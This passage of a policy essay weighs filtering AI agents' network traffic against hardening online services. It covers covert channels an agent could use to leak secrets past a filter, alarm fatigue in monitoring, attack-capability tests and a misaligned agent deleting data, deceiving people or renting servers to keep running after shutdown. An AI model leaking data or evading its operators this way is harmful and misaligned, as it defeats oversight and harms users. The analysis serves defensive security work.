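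*Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) removed the need to change the computers on the network. The first packet of each new connection went to a controller, which allowed or refused the connection and instructed the switches to treat the remaining packets the same way. The system ran at Stanford University for four months with over 300 computers, and its designers estimated that one controller could manage more than 10,000.

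Central control that refuses connections by default therefore works on a real network. But SANE's design relied on most office machines contacting "a predictable handful of local services". An agent that repairs code in one company's repository may do the same, but an agent with a general brief to research and buy things doesn't, and the case for open access is strongest for that kind of agent.

Tran and colleagues present their default refusal as the same principle as off-by-default networking, which Ballani and colleagues proposed in 2005. In their design, however, the sender's organisation grants permission, whereas in the 2005 proposal the receiving machine did, which let services protect themselves. That protection helps little when a service needs to accept traffic from strangers. Although they were designing a filter, Ballani and colleagues concede a substantial part of the case for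 hardening services. They acknowledge that for public servers there is often no way to tell an attack from legitimate traffic, and they describe secure operating systems as the first line of defence against attacks that take over a machine.

### What a permitted service adds

Ethane had a weakness common to all allowlists. If machine A may contact B but not C, and B may contact C, then B can pass messages from A to C. Casado and colleagues called this a hard problem, and they had to trust B not to do it.

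Trust in B can also fail even if B isn't malicious, because an agent that takes over B gains its connections. OpenAI's internal package mirror carried this risk. The filter may still have worked as its owner intended, since the agent contacted only a permitted service.

A long allowlist makes the problem worse. The preset list in OpenAI's Codex has about 70 domains. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that an agent could find and exploit, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or just over 50%. The 1% is invented, and the risks are probably not independent, because large companies run many of these domains and one security team may cover several. Still, the calculation shows why an operator can't judge a list by the reputation of its typical entry.

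A filter therefore depends on the security of the services it permits. This supports the case for hardening, but if traffic is unfiltered, every service that an agent could gain from attacking has to be secure. An allowlist reduces that number to 70, and somebody can check them. The deployer can also put a filter around an internal mirror, so that an agent that takes over the mirror gains less, but it can't do this for somebody else's registry.

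### The confinement problem

The dependence on permitted services is one case of a rule that Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, worked out for programs on a shared computer. He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it revealed nothing to the program's owner. He observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

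Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which could encode information about the customer in the amount. Covert channels are not intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed, which an outsider using the same machine can measure. Such a channel may be very slow, but with suitable coding, any effect above zero is enough to carry a message reliably.

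The safest rule would be total isolation, under which the program calls no other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical" and replaced it with a rule of transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. This deals with Ethane's machine B, which would have to be either trustworthy or under the same restrictions as A.

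The legitimate and covert channels need a further safeguard. Lampson proposed that the customer determine in advance what goes into each of them and that the system make the program conform, for example by slowing it down so that its speed reveals nothing. This can be inefficient. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose an unreasonable loss of performance. Lampson had already suggested limiting how much information the covert channels could carry, a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage.

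For an agent online, a request to a package registry is a legitimate channel, and the timing of the request is a covert one. Outside services such as the registry aren't confined, so an agent with even one of them on its allowlist isn't confined in Lampson's sense unless the deployer trusts that service completely. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He accepted that a program that works unconfined might not work when confined, which is the loss of usefulness that the premise about filters predicts.

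### How much 1,000 requests can reveal

Filtering an agent's traffic is cheaper than securing the services it reaches, but it can still give a strong guarantee. Suppose the filter permits 1,000 requests in one run, and each must be an identical copy of one of 64 approved page requests. Each choice conveys at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the agent's choices of page can convey at most 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, to anyone who can see which pages it fetched.

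That is about as much text as a short paragraph, which is more than enough to leak a secret. A random 12-character password drawn from the 94 printable keyboard characters contains about 79 bits, so an agent could send it in 14 requests. A 256-bit encryption key would take 43 requests. But a terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, contains 8 trillion bits and would take about 1.3 trillion requests, or 42 years at 1,000 requests a second.

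So a filter that gives the weights excellent protection gives a password almost none. Keeping the password away from the agent solves this, as NVIDIA separately recommends and Cloudflare's proxy design allows.

The 6,000 bits count only the choice of page. If an observer could also distinguish 16 possible arrival times for each request, every request would carry 4 more bits and the total would rise to 10,000. The filter could remove this channel by releasing requests on a fixed schedule, though this would slow the agent down. A more serious limitation is that the calculation holds only if the agent cannot write anything of its own. One 10-kilobyte form submission can hold 80,000 bits, more than 13 times the 6,000 allowed for the whole run. The calculation therefore gives no useful limit for the agent with the restaurant booking or any other agent that fills in forms.

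It also measures only how much information gets out, not how much damage the requests do. Ballani and colleagues note that an attack that takes over a machine needs only one or a few packets. A list of 64 fixed requests would still help against such attacks, because someone could test every request on the service beforehand, though sequences of requests would need some thought. An agent this restricted could do only narrow jobs, such as checking a set of pages for changes, but for those jobs the premise that no filter keeps both safety and usefulness is false.

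### Ten harmful requests in a million

When a job requires an agent to write free text and visit unfamiliar sites, the filter has to estimate whether each request is harmful. If harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a small error rate will raise mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem.

Suppose agents send a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. The filter catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. The operator gets roughly 1,010 alarms, of which only about 1% are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless request in 100,000, or 0.001%.

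If people review the alarms at two minutes each, they need about 34 hours to find 10 harmful requests. They may also stop looking carefully. NVIDIA warns that users who face repeated approval requests can start agreeing out of habit, without reading. It still wants fresh approval for each action that breaks the sandbox's rules, rather than one approval that covers all later runs. Asking each time avoids this habit only if the rules already permit nearly everything the agent ordinarily does, which is why NVIDIA recommends tightly drawn allowlists to reduce the number of prompts.

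Automatic blocking avoids the need for review, but false alarms interrupt the agent's work. If 0.1% of requests are wrongly blocked, the errors are independent, and each blocked request ends the task, about 3% of tasks with 30 requests would fail, and 26% of tasks with 300. Long tasks are also the ones people most want an agent to do alone.

The classifier in Tran and colleagues' design could prevent most of the false alarms. If it sent only the riskiest 10,000 of the million requests for contextual judgement, and those included all 10 harmful ones, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 1,000. About half the alarms would then be real. But this assumes that the classifier never leaves a harmful request to the fixed rules alone. Tran and colleagues list accurate risk classification as an open problem.

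The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and a larger share of alarms would be real for a deployer whose agents misbehave more often. A destination allowlist avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate harm. It blocks every destination that isn't on the list, and its errors depend on how well the list fits the job.

### The end-to-end argument and its two uses

The end-to-end argument, that some jobs can be completed only by the endpoints, is a more general reason to doubt that a filter could ever judge requests completely. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) still allows that a network may improve performance by doing part of such a job.

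The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk, the memory, the copying software or the network can each damage the file. A network that checks every packet guards only against its own errors, so an application that needs an accurate copy still has to compare the stored copy with the original. With that comparison in place, the network's checks only reduce how often the application has to repeat the copy.

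Programmers at MIT wrongly assumed that their network made transfers reliable because it checked data on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while the data was in its memory, where no check applied. It corrupted many of an operating system's source files, which their owners had to repair by hand from old listings.

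The argument favours hardening when applied to a service. A request to delete a version of a package is legitimate if it comes from the package's owner and an attack if it comes from a stranger, and the registry records who owns each package. A filter would need its own up-to-date copy of that record, and the registry has to make the check anyway. The MIT case also suggests that operators who rely on filters may neglect their own checks because they believe someone upstream has already checked.

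A network filter that catches only some harmful requests is less effective against an agent than against random errors, because an agent can keep trying until a request gets through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. The deployer can reduce this to 1% by stopping the agent at the first blocked attempt. The filter then serves mainly as an alarm, and the deployer has to tolerate false alarms.

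The argument supports filtering when applied to the agent, since nobody can rely on a manipulable agent to restrain itself. Tran and colleagues' use of it is consistent with the 1984 paper. Saltzer and colleagues wanted applications to encrypt their own messages, but they accepted that a network might also encrypt everything automatically, to stop a misbehaving program from deliberately exposing information. They treated preventing such exposure and protecting an application's own messages as separate requirements, and said that neither mechanism could meet both.

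But Tran and colleagues overstate what central control can do when they write that it "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere". They acknowledge that a manipulated context can mislead the checker and that it has no control over outside services.

*Revisiting End-to-End in a World Without Ambient End-to-End Reachability* (Fjeldstrom, 2026) offers terms that help distinguish the two uses. It is one person's expired draft and has no standing as an internet standard. The "semantic endpoint" is the application that can determine what a message means and whether it succeeded, while the "proximate endpoint" is the firewall or gateway that first admits or refuses the message. The two endpoints do different jobs, so being allowed through one is no reason to remove the checks at the other.

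Fjeldstrom's definition also requires an endpoint to be a component that people trust to make decisions. A misaligned or compromised agent doesn't meet that requirement, however well it understands its own request. The deployer's proxy meets it for decisions about where the agent may connect, and the registry meets it for decisions about who may delete a package. Fjeldstrom adds that computers on the network of the early 1980s were few and professionally managed, so it was reasonable then to leave each one to protect itself. Under the proposal to leave agents' traffic unfiltered, every service on today's internet would have to protect itself too.

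The end-to-end argument is therefore a good reason to harden services, but it doesn't justify removing the filters. Under that argument, protection is complete only if the services themselves provide it, though filters can still provide part of it if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

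## Can services be hardened against every malicious input?

A skilled team can harden a small service with a clear job until almost no input breaks it, and in a few cases can prove that none does. Nobody has done this for the internet as a whole, which is roughly what the premise requires. Since 2025, AI has made flaws much easier to find, but fixes haven't kept up. A weaker version of the premise, in which some services are compromised but the damage stays inside them, is easier to support.

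### What "secure" has to mean

A service's state consists of what it has stored and what it has sent out. Each input moves the service to another state, and its specification forbids some states. For example, a package registry is in a forbidden state if it offers a version of a package that the package's owner never approved. The service is secure, relative to its specification, if no sequence of inputs can take it from its starting state to a forbidden one.

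Testing can't show that a service withstands every malicious input, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different messages of 100 bytes alone. A proof instead uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every operation and excludes the forbidden states. For the registry, the invariant could be that every version on offer has a valid approval from the owner. The programmers then have to show that each of the registry's few dozen operations, such as uploading, deleting or transferring a package, preserves this condition for any input.

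So "safe against every malicious input" is a precise claim, and sometimes a provable one, though it covers only what the specification forbids.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Most hardening doesn't come close to proving a service secure, but it makes certain mistakes impossible or nearly so. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker who controls the data written there can often take over the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent these errors, partly by rejecting dangerous code before it runs and partly by checking each access as it happens.

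This would remove a large share of known flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. About two-thirds of those published in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, are memory errors of these two kinds. The sample isn't random, since it includes many projects written in C. The remaining third includes errors of logic that a programmer can make in any language. One in the chat server Rocket.Chat let an attacker skip the login and become an administrator, and one in the encryption library wolfSSL let an attacker forge certificates. One of the memory errors, in the network monitor Suricata, is in a Rust source file. Rust lets programmers switch off its checks for a block of code or call a library written in C, and a mistake there can still cause a memory error.

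Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed language-theoretic security from about 2011 to deal with malformed input. The approach treats acceptable inputs as a formal language with a written grammar. A small program called a recogniser checks each input against the grammar and accepts or rejects all of it before any other code processes it. Many services instead interpret an input piece by piece while acting on it. LibreOffice, for example, had a flaw in which it used the encryption key length given in a PDF file without checking it, and wrote outside the memory reserved for the key. A recogniser would have rejected a length outside the permitted range.

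This works only if the grammar is simple. With the simplest kinds of grammar, the recogniser always reaches an answer, and engineers can check that two programs accept exactly the same inputs. When an input can contain a program, as a document with scripts does, no general method can determine in advance everything that program will do. Many popular formats have complicated grammars, and an operator can't simplify them without rejecting files people already have. A recogniser also can't determine who is entitled to make a well-formed request, so the service still needs its own permission checks.

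### Proofs and compartments

Formal verification gives the strongest assurance, because a computer-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves exactly as specified. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program running on seL4 can crash the kernel or make it overrun its memory.

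The work took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, a service with a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years. Later teams could reuse the project's tools and methods, and AI may reduce the effort much further. But somebody still has to decide what the specification should require.

A verified core can protect a system whose other parts are unverified. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. When the programme started, a team of professional attackers could take over such an aircraft with little trouble. Engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's software on seL4 and divided it into compartments that could communicate only along approved routes.

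In 2015 the attackers tried again, starting with access to one compartment of the helicopter's computer, a bigger advantage than a real attacker could expect. They failed to break out of it or interfere with the flight controls. This is strong evidence that compartments can hold when the software separating them is small and proven, but it comes from one team testing one vehicle for six weeks. A helicopter also accepts commands from very few parties, whereas a public website has to accept requests from strangers.

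Online services also use compartments, usually virtual machines or containers, but the software that separates them rarely comes with a proof like seL4's. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes a serious one in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for cloud services. It let a virtual machine reach the host computer's memory. Another flaw, in the container program runc, let a container write to the host's files. Operators who rely on such compartments still have to patch the software that separates them.

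### What a proof leaves out

A service can be insecure despite a flawless proof if its specification is wrong. If the local government with the property map had based its specification on the system as built, a proof would have confirmed that the server accepts the access tokens sent to every visitor's browser.

A system with a security proof can also be configured insecurely. The seL4 proof guarantees that the kernel enforces the permissions an engineer sets. If the engineer gives the helicopter's camera permission to write to the flight controls, the kernel will allow those writes.

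Proofs also depend on assumptions about hardware. Klein and colleagues assumed that the processor behaved as documented, and in the first version they also had to trust the compiler and some hand-written machine code. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that use small differences in a processor's timing to read data across boundaries that the software had set correctly. Both use covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

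Even a secure login page will admit anyone who has the right password. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers intrusions that its security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Exploits were the most common way in, but accounted for only 32% of cases. In cloud systems their share was 6%, SecurityWeek reports. Fraudulent phone calls accounted for 23% of the cloud cases, breaches of third parties for 17%, stolen credentials for 16%, fraudulent emails for 15% and insiders for 14%. Stopping every exploit would therefore not have prevented the initial break-in in roughly two-thirds of all the cases and more than nine-tenths of the cloud ones.

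Human attackers were behind nearly all of those cases, and agents may prefer other methods, but the early evidence on agents is similar. In *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (2026), Sabin reports that agents that strayed outside their tests used stolen logins and exposed access keys. A security researcher who studied the incidents called the techniques "quite rudimentary". This partly supports the premise, since operators already know how to prevent most such attacks, but it also shows that much of the work of securing services doesn't involve making code correct.

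### AI on the defenders' side

Until recently, finding flaws took so much expert time that nobody could expect most services to be free of them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge aimed to change that by having teams build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The contest covered C and Java projects, according to *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of it. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems searched 54 million lines of real code containing 63 planted flaws. They found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

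Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the organisers knew what counted as an answer. But the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them.

General-purpose models soon did more. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two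 versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Firefox is the best evidence that hardening can work, but it also gives reason for caution. A defender can run a model on the source code before release and fix everything it finds, leaving much less for an attacker with the same model. If software contains a limited number of flaws, enough rounds of this should nearly exhaust them. But the second search of Firefox found far more than the first, so a clean result from one model is weak evidence of what the next one will find. The defender has to keep checking new code and stay ahead of every attacker's model indefinitely.

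Epoch AI, a research group, counted published flaws from 21 large software organisations after Anthropic and OpenAI began using their models for defence. In June 2026, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws was more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Some of that rise probably came from new interest in looking for bugs, not only from better tools.

### From a finding to an installed fix

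A flaw remains dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix. Anthropic's work on open-source projects shows how many findings never reach that stage. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the report and patch counts for May, when Glasswing was about six weeks old.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
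|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted | Not counted |

Between the two dates, flaws were found faster than they were fixed. Anthropic reported about 3,500 more and maintainers patched about 530, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. The patched share did rise from 6% to 12%, and maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports.

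Human review causes the first delay. By November, outside security firms had examined 6,376 candidate flaws, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had forwarded only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers, partly for lack of capacity. It sent most of its reports, 3,225, straight to maintainers without independent review, and these may include false alarms. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write a fix. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

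Outsiders have found problems with the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard gave 421 patched flaws, but the ledger had only 202 marked as fixed. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, so he has a commercial interest, but anyone could repeat his comparison. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also thought there was "something fishy about the data", and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. These doubts make the number of serious flaws uncertain, but they don't suggest that flaws were fixed any faster.

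Organisations patch flaws faster when they own the code. Anthropic says customers of its code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own software. Cloudflare and Mozilla also fix their own code. The premise that services can be hardened is therefore much more plausible for a company with its own engineers than for a volunteer's library that thousands of other services use.

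Even after a patch exists, users may take a long time to install it. An official speaking about DARPA's contest said health-care organisations take an average of 491 days to patch software (*Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Attackers are usually quicker. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. In 23% of cases, the attack came on or before the day of publication.

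Mandiant's figures are worse. Its average time from the release of a patch to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud (2026) now estimates it at minus 7 days, which means that attackers often exploit a flaw before there is a patch. This is compatible with Garrity's result, which is a median measured from publication, because attacks that start long before a patch can pull an average below zero. Prompt patching would have prevented many of the attacks in Garrity's data, but it can't stop an attack that comes before the patch. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now tells federal bodies to fix the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, far less than the 491 days a hospital can take.

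It is less clear that AI has already made attacks more common. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, says that confirmed attacks on newly published serious flaws rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Garrity, who counts flaws of all severities, finds that about 200 were attacked within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in earlier periods. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, 14 had been exploited, close to the rate for flaws in general. By mid-2026, the surge in flaws found with AI hadn't led to a similar surge in attacks, though attacks can come months or years after a flaw is published.

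### How far attackers' models get

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out a whole network attack. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. As The Decoder describes it, the agent starts without any passwords and must find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

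No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's later figure was 3.

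These results show what happens to networks whose owners have not hardened them. AISI's agents began with access to the network, no one was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI says it can't tell from these tests whether the models could attack well-defended systems, and it advises ordinary measures such as installing updates and controlling access. The tests therefore don't refute the hardening premise, but they give less reason to expect that a breach will stay small, because the agents managed to move from one machine to the next.

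More recent tests have used real products. Irregular, which tests models for security risks, describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tasks where models had to meet a security objective that an attacker might have. The targets were current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks that Irregular graded as easy, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of those it graded as medium, up from 15%.

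Operators can't assume that only a few companies will control these abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 but didn't finish it, and AISI warns that open models may not match the later jump to Mythos Preview as quickly. If they do, operators will have only a few months between learning of a new attack ability and facing agents that have it and that no company can switch off.

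### One weak service among 10,000

Suppose an agent can reach 10,000 services, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use. Most operators could not honestly claim a risk that low. The chance that at least one service has such a flaw is still 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%, and the expected number of flawed services is 10.

To bring the chance of even one usable flaw down to 1%, the rate for each service would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousandfold improvement on a rate that was already good. That improvement would also have to last as the code changes. If new code adds a one-in-a-million risk to every service each month, the chance that at least one becomes vulnerable within five years is about 45%.

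The calculation assumes that flaws are independent, which may overstate the risk, because many services run the same software. If the 10,000 services form 100 groups of 100, and every service in a group shares the same code, the chance of at least one usable flaw falls from 99.995% to about 9.5%. But a flaw in one service would then expose all 100 in its group, so the expected number of vulnerable services is still 10. Shared code also makes repairs easier, since one patch can protect a whole group if all 100 operators install it.

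The 0.1% figure is invented, and agents don't try every service they can reach, but trying them is becoming cheap. AISI puts the price of one long run of its network simulation at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three on that test. At DeepSeek's price, 10,000 runs would cost about $12,000. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) notes that an attacker needs only one gap, so defenders have to cover every part of a system all the time.

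### When a breach can stay small

A defender of the premise can reply that one breached service need not matter. If an agent breaks into a site that holds only a public bus timetable, has no passwords and can't reach other machines, the operator restores the site from a backup and fixes the flaw. On this view, the goal is to keep any single break from doing serious damage, which is far more achievable than making 10,000 services perfect. The helicopter trial worked this way, since the attackers kept the compartment they started with and gained nothing else from it.

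A breach can spread when the breached service gives the agent a way into others. If each breached service leads to *k* others on average, ten initial breaches grow to an expected total of 10 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …), which is 10/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. The total is 20 when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the expected number keeps growing until the agent runs out of services to attack. Halving *k* can therefore prevent more breaches than halving the number of flaws.

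Operators can lower *k* by removing stored passwords, giving each program only the permissions it needs, and making every machine prove its identity even inside the company's own network. This last practice is part of what security specialists call zero trust. Nichols and colleagues cite a survey of 4,000 IT companies in which only 18% had put all the elements of zero trust in place.

Even if the bus timetable site holds no data, an agent might also want its computer and internet connection, which it could use to attack other services from an unsuspicious address. To prevent this, the site's operator has to block most of its outgoing connections, which is a form of traffic filtering. The more plausible version of the hardening premise therefore gives up the idea that secure services make filtering unnecessary, though the filters run on the service's machines and under its operator's control.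 This arrangement is practical because a timetable site has little reason to contact anyone, so its server is much easier to filter than an agent.

### Old systems and the case for disconnecting them

Hardening a service assumes that someone maintains it. Many routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks no longer get updates from their makers, and attackers favour them because security software often can't run on them. Google Cloud reports that intruders using one piece of malware on such equipment stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which many organisations keep logs. Garrity notes that CISA issued a directive in 2026 on edge devices that their makers no longer support.

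Neglect is a problem for ordinary websites too. Software for managing website content, much of it WordPress plugins, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's count. A plugin's author may have stopped maintaining it years ago, and the owner of a small site may not know it is there. AI can write a patch for abandoned code if the source is available, but the patch doesn't help if the owner never installs it. Replacing equipment that still works costs money. An owner can instead put a gateway in front of the old system to block known attacks, but that is again a filter.

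In *The Galactica option*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) proposes disconnecting much of what is now online. He doubts that most things need a connection, giving examples such as home refrigerators, electricity substations and his own car, and thinks many of them went online only because they could. He estimates that this would improve security by "about 1000X", the same improvement the 10,000 services need, but he offers the figure as a rough impression rather than a measurement.

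Sloan admits that isolation can fail, citing the attack on Iran's centrifuges, in which someone carried malware into an isolated plant on a USB stick (he places it at Fordo, though the plant was Natanz). Disconnected equipment is also harder to update, so its flaws accumulate and reconnecting it later becomes more dangerous. And a utility that takes its substations offline may have to send an engineer to fix a fault that someone now fixes from a control room, unless it connects them through a private network.

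Disconnecting services does little to reduce the chance that an agent will find a weak one somewhere. If half of the 10,000 services were offline and each of the rest still had a 0.1% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be 99.3%. Reducing that to 1% would mean leaving only about 10 connected. The benefit also depends on which services are disconnected. Taking a substation offline removes a target whose failure could cut power to a town, while taking a refrigerator offline removes a computer that an agent could use to attack somebody else. A package registry, a bank or a booking site has to stay online to do its job.

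## Harm done through requests a service is meant to accept

Even if no service had an exploitable flaw, an agent could do serious harm by logging in with a leaked password, deleting files it has permission to delete, or talking someone into sending money. The premise that agents are harmless once exploits fail is therefore false as stated, though services could bring it closer to the truth by checking what an agent's owner has allowed it to do. These checks work well for purchases and other actions on the owner's account, but they do little to protect people from deception and nothing when the recipient wants what the agent is sending.

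Security specialists knew about this kind of harm long before AI agents. *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, explains that unwanted automated traffic often misuses a site's valid functions instead of attacking its flaws. Unlike scripts, which mostly repeat one such misuse, an agent can work out new ones as it goes.

### Five kinds of harm without an exploit

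Suppose that every service does exactly what its specification says. A misaligned agent could still do harm in at least five ways.

| What the agent does | Who could refuse | What they would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a leaked password that still works | The service that holds the account | That the sender isn't the account's owner |
| Misuses permission its owner granted | The service where the agent acts | What the owner wanted |
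| Deceives or pressures a person | The person, or the platform that carries the message | Whether the message is true and what the agent is after |
| Overloads a service with acceptable requests | The service | Which requests belong together, and how many it can bear |
| Deals with a willing recipient | The recipient, who doesn't want to | Where the data or money came from, and a reason to care |

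An agent with a leaked password can get past even a secure login page. Akamai's blog post *Beyond Vulnerabilities* says this abuse is very hard to detect because an attacker with valid credentials looks much like a legitimate user. Akamai sells protection against such abuse. The service can look for indirect signs, such as a login from a new country, or reject passwords that appear in published leaks. Neither check catches an agent that finds a password before anyone publishes it and connects from a server in the right country. The login page is working as specified when it accepts that password, even though the account's owner would call the login a break-in.

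The second case doesn't involve a stolen secret. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space in an online photo store and gives it permission to delete. The agent deletes ten years of family photos because that is the quickest way to free up space. The agent had permission, and the store can't tell from the request that the owner wanted to keep the photos. The store can still limit the harm by keeping deleted photos for 30 days, but a mail service can't undo the sending of a message that someone has already read.

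When an agent deceives someone, its target is a person rather than a service. A mail server will deliver a well-written lie because its function is to deliver mail.

Requests can overload a service even when each one is welcome. The Philadelphia police could discard one invented tip, but 5,000 plausible ones a day would make the tip line useless. The agents needn't intend this. OWASP notes that site owners often report heavy misuse as an attack meant to knock the site offline, when the overload was only a side effect. Requests can also take up too much of people's time. If a volunteer needs 20 minutes to review a proposed change to some free software, 200 agents that each propose one change a week create about 67 hours of work a week. If those changes go to 200 different projects, no project's volunteers would notice anything odd, but together they would still lose the same 67 hours. Actuarial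 Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes volunteer communities in science and engineering as already facing an "agentic tidal wave".

In the last case, the agent and the service both want the exchange. An agent that has copied a customer database might sell it to a criminal, whose server accepts the upload. Or it might rent computing power from a seller who doesn't vet customers, and keep running there after its operator has shut it down. Hardening protects a service against its visitors, so it can't help when the two cooperate to harm someone else. Better security on the buyer's server would, if anything, make the stolen data harder to recover. An allowlist on the agent's side could stop the sale because the buyer wouldn't be on it.

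### How well AI persuades people

The third case would matter much less if people were hard to persuade. The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans in advance.

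In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They also included a tournament group, roughly the best tenth of 1,154 online workers.

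| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

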